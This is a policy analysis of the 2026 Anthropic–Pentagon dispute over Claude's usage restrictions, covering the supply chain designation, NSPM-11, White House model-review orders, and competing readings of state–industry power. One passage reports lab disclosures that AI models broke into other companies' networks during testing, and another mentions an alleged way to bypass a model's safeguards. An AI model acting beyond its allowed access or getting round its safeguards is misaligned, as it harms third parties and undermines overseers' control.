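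On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a decision.

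### Replacing Claude

The military kept using Claude after the ban. TribLive reported in March that, according to two defence officials, Claude was still helping to analyse intelligence as the Iran war entered its third week. The military confirmed only that it was using "advanced AI tools" and that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. Hegseth's six-month transition allowed this, but the continued use fits poorly with the claim that Claude was an urgent danger.

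The replacement also missed its deadline of September 1, which was 180 days after the chief information officer's order of March 5. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a battlefield data and targeting platform, had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

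Accounts conflict on when the relationship ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. But government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and according to Michael, some classified systems had still not switched in September. The accounts may refer to different events, since the Pentagon could cancel a direct contract and still use Claude through Palantir. No official appears to have confirmed publicly that the Pentagon met its September target.

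It is also unclear how much performance the military lost or gained. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had led the break with Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. That official attributed the gap mainly to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

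Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company began offering its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started deploying Mythos.

### NSPM-11

In June the White House turned several of the Pentagon's demands into general policy. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security agencies, directs those agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company can prevent the use of, disable, degrade, or materially modify an AI system that military personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, linked this clause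 directly to the Anthropic dispute.

The clause may matter more to OpenAI than it would have to Anthropic, because OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and controls the classifiers around them, whereas Anthropic had no way to reach a deployed model. Its wording can be read two ways. If government approval can permit any of the listed powers, OpenAI could keep whatever controls the Pentagon accepts, but if approval can permit only modifications, OpenAI could not keep any control that prevents the military from using the system.

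It is less clear whether the clause forbids usage restrictions that exist only in a contract, since a contract term alone does not enable a company to stop anything. But Michael argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto", and officials could apply the same reasoning to the memorandum.

The White House also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may end a contract for default, when the contractor has broken its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The instruction covers subcontracts, so a lab could not avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The exceptions would let an agency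 keep a supplier it could not quickly replace.

Other provisions rely on cooperation. The memorandum gave agencies until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another. Agencies could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, run joint exercises that simulate attacks, and strengthen data centre security. Officials must also begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts who could help when needed, though the memorandum gives no one the power to conscript them.

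### What each lever can compel

| Lever | What the government can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | Buy from another lab or end a contract | Make a lab sell, or stop others from buying |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Under Lin's ruling, treat an open dispute over terms as sabotage |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclude a supplier from Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | Make a lab change its terms, or ban its unrelated business |
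| Defense Production Act | Require a company to put defence orders first | Possibly, make a lab drop its usage restrictions; the Anthropic case did not test this |
| NSPM-11 contract rules | Require new contract terms and end contracts with firms that repeatedly conflict with policy | Bind a lab that does no government work |
| NSPM-11 partnerships and reserve | Offer security help and recruit outside experts | Require anyone to take part |

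Of these options, only the Defense Production Act might force an unwilling lab to supply its model. An order to deliver Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions would have been fairly simple to carry out, because those restrictions were contractual. An order to retrain a model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be harder to enforce, because the lab's own engineers would have to do the work.

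The other levers put pressure on a lab by reducing its business. So far that has not changed Anthropic's position, and its revenue has kept growing. Government lawyers cited this growth as evidence that the designation had done little harm, but Lin gave it little weight because she had suspended the measures in March. The case therefore does not show how long Anthropic could have kept refusing with all the measures in force. A smaller lab that depended more on defence contractors would have found it harder to refuse. The designation may also discourage companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

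## Is this state control, corporate capture or a fused military-industrial arrangement?

The government shut Anthropic out of military work but did not get the company to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. This dispute fits more than one reading of the relationship, but the readings lead to more clearly different predictions on four practical questions.

| | State control | Corporate capture | Fused arrangement |
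|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets permitted uses? | The government, even over a lab's objections | The labs, or officials who adopt the labs' terms | Both, in private negotiation |
| Who can leave at bearable cost? | The government | The labs | Neither |
| Who assesses risk? | Government testers who can stop a release | The labs, whose findings officials accept | Labs and agencies together, mostly in secret |
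| Who oversees the relationship? | The executive branch | Officials who depend on the firms for advice | Mainly the participants |

### State control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast state control in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He argued that systems much smarter than humans would decide military contests, that no start-up could protect them from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command them. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

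In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) thought the government was unlikely to take ownership of the labs, because several of the companies involved were worth more than $1 trillion each and policymakers would not want to lose the benefits of competition. They expected it instead to add one form of control after another until it had met its security concerns. The controls they list range from monitoring and early access to models, through approval of customers and training runs, to appointing a lab's executives.

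Events have followed the second forecast more closely so far. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of developing classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

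The order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, warned that participation in voluntary schemes tends to become expected once most of an industry joins. The criteria are also secret, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them.

Officials went beyond these voluntary terms within weeks. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both episodes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's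 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards but offered no specifics. Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, which turned out to be temporary.

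These two episodes are better evidence of state control than the Pentagon contracts because they affected ordinary customers. A lab can avoid procurement rules by turning down government work, but export controls still apply to it.

However, the labs still own their models, decide what to train and run their own safeguards. Cheng and Katzke would reply that a government can get the control it wants without ownership. That is convincing for decisions about release, where officials did override or delay the companies' plans, but less so for the relationship as a whole. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a drug, yet few people would call the drug industry nationalised. If every form of government control counts as soft nationalisation, the forecast could hardly have been wrong. A stricter version of the forecast would require the government to direct what the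 labs build, and none of the measures made public so far does that.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has until 2028 to come true, but the early signs are against it. The labs have not merged, and the Pentagon has been adding suppliers. Its 2025 agreements are capped at $200 million each, a tiny fraction of the trillions he expected. He did allow that the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than literal nationalisation. The Cairo Review also predicts something like the defence industry, with private ownership, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. But defence contractors also lobby the government and share staff with it, so this weaker version of state control is hard to distinguish from a fused arrangement.

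### Corporate capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This suggests that a single AI policy counts as capture only if a company sought it, the company's efforts changed what the government did, and the company benefited at the public's expense. This is a stricter standard than the common use of "regulatory capture" for any policy a company likes.

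Researchers have mostly studied the first two parts. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews help explain how influence works but do not measure how often it succeeds.

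Khlaaf, the AI safety specialist, thinks the Pentagon contracts let labs set the agenda, because the labs forecast the risks of their own future models. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. If the Pentagon believes there is an arms race, it has reason to buy more AI. Khlaaf wants independent experts to assess the risks, and considers letting labs judge matters of life and death a "subversion of democratic processes".

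The conflict of interest is real, but some of Khlaaf's evidence counts against her argument. She cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Those disclosures embarrassed the labs and make at least one kind of loss of control look less speculative. The labs also know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. A sensible buyer would ask for the labs' forecasts and then check them, and the NSA's classified tests could check those about cyberattacks.

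The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical version of the June order in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Companies sought a shorter window and got one, though that doesn't prove they caused the change. The third part of the test is harder to judge, because the public loses if the NSA needs more than 30 days to find a dangerous capability, and nobody outside the government knows how long its tests take.

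By August officials had turned the order into detailed rules for reviewing models, which they showed to large companies but did not publish. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that most open-source developers had not seen the rules. Knowing the rules early helps a company plan, but the White House told companies that the reviews would not yet cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is therefore a weak case of capture, because the large developers of closed models who saw the rules early also bear the burden of review.

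In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. This self-regulation comes closer to corporate capture, because the companies avoided binding rules and helped shape the alternative. But they did not all want the same thing, as Anthropic had been calling for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models.

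That call led to the best-known accusation of capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks has a reasonable concern, since a large lab can afford compliance costs that might put a smaller one out of business. But the government has not adopted the plan, so it fails the second part of the test. The plan would also slow Anthropic down. The charge would be stronger if Congress passed a version with costs that only the largest labs could bear, or exempted those labs from its toughest rules.

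Reflection, a start-up that won a classified agreement in May before it had released a model, may be a different kind of case. Warren asked the Pentagon how it had chosen the company and whether any official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award. Her letter does not establish that any such contact occurred.

The supply chain risk designation is the main problem for the corporate capture reading, because a captured government would be unlikely to punish one of the industry's leading companies. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day Hegseth ordered Anthropic's exclusion, which could suggest that some companies have captured the government at the expense of others. But OpenAI could have benefited from the decision without causing it, and no public evidence shows that other labs asked for the designation.

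### A fused arrangement

The vocabulary for this reading comes from President Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address of January 1961. He warned against "the acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by a military-industrial complex, meaning the permanent combination of a large military and a large arms industry. The word "unsought" covers influence that grows out of routine cooperation, without a plot on either side. He also warned that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy.

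Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, argues in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024) that cloud companies and venture-funded start-ups have joined the traditional arms makers in that complex, and that their investors profit from a sense of urgency about AI and China. Some people inside the defence establishment describe a similar convergence without objecting to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) write that defence, industry, finance and data infrastructure are becoming more integrated. They treat this integration as a source of national strength, though they want clearer rules for who is accountable when AI shapes a commander's decision.

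People have moved between the AI industry and the national security agencies in both directions. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA until that February, to its board. A year later the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. These appointments show that the two sides have access to each other and share expertise, but not that anyone changed a decision. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to appoint Nakasone, since it has to protect its models from foreign spies. Even so, the NSA now decides which of OpenAI's models need special review.

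The contracts add to these ties by placing OpenAI engineers with military commands and providing for information exchanges. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the labs were "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than outsiders had understood.

The safety talks of summer 2026 are stronger evidence because the two sides worked out rules together in private. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework for reviewing new models was complete, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed it in a closed meeting at the White House. 高 reported that they were still discussing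 whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. The Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director shared responsibility, with no single official in charge.

Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the meeting to ask how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", while companies proposed ideas that would keep federal contracts flowing. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) noted that the framework was still secret in September. Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason does not apply to basic facts such as which companies take part and what happens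 when a model fails.

Critics can object that the fused reading fits almost any evidence, because it treats cooperation as proof that the government and the labs are close and a public fight as a quarrel between partners. To be testable, the reading must specify what would count against it. It would be wrong if either side regularly got its way over the other's determined opposition, or if either could leave the arrangement quickly and with little loss. It would also be wrong if records showed that the promised briefings and exercises rarely took place, or if an independent body set the rules and published them.

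Anthropic's case only partly meets this standard. The Pentagon broke with a trusted supplier, and the company could bear the loss. The Pentagon found the separation harder, because replacing Claude took longer than planned. The reading fits OpenAI better, though OpenAI has not yet had a comparable public dispute to test it.

### Rival remedies

People who think private companies hold too much power tend to favour public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for the government to take over the AI companies without compensating their owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize it. But the Act does not provide for taking over a company, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding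 themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would give that state the models outright and leave no company able to refuse it.

Milder proposals avoid some of these problems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about federal shares or profit-sharing. Either plan would give the government a financial interest in companies that it also buys from and regulates, which could bring the two sides closer together. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for "public AI", models that governments build and run as an alternative to corporate ones. Public AI would reduce dependence on a few companies without seizing any of them, but it would not limit what the military does with AI unless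 Congress added rules.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, rejects both full nationalisation and government stakes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas a government that co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. This is a good argument against equity stakes, but it largely doesn't address military purchasing. The Pentagon already picks firms when it awards contracts, and it can shape their products without owning a share.

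Several senators have pursued a third remedy, closer oversight by Congress. In U.S. Senate letters (2026) dated March 25, Mark Warner and five other senators asked companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, which models they had supplied and whether their contracts required human supervision of autonomous attacks. They also asked whether an engineer with a security clearance who saw misuse could alert company leaders who had no clearance. Such an engineer may be the only person at the company who knows of a problem and may be unable to describe it to anyone with the authority to act, which is a practical weakness in OpenAI's reliance on cleared staff. The senators also asked when a company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use, and whether its contract restricted it from doing so.

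Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6 to request the full text of all eight classified agreements announced in May. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of those companies terms it had not offered Anthropic. The answer would help show whether the dispute was really about the two red lines. She complained that the Pentagon had given no such details despite earlier requests. Individual senators can ask for documents, but only a committee or a full chamber can compel a company to hand them over.

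Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2026, which will give them that power from January. On November 20 Trump signed an order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), that could weaken it. Federal contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). They must also follow the administration's instructions to withhold communications that it considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and become ineligible for new ones.

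The White House defends Trump's contractor executive order by arguing that agencies will not share sensitive information with contractors if Congress can obtain it from the contractors. That concern is legitimate for some military secrets, but the order applies to all of the roughly 100,000 federal contractors. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, argues that the order forces companies to choose between risking the survival of their business now and facing contempt of Congress later.

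The order affects one of the few ways outsiders could learn what the labs' classified agreements contain. It appears to cover answers to congressional requests, so it is less clear whether it would stop a lab from reporting misuse without being asked. Anthropic has less Pentagon business to lose than its rivals and may be more willing to answer questions. But the order also applies to Anthropic if it sells Claude directly to civilian agencies.
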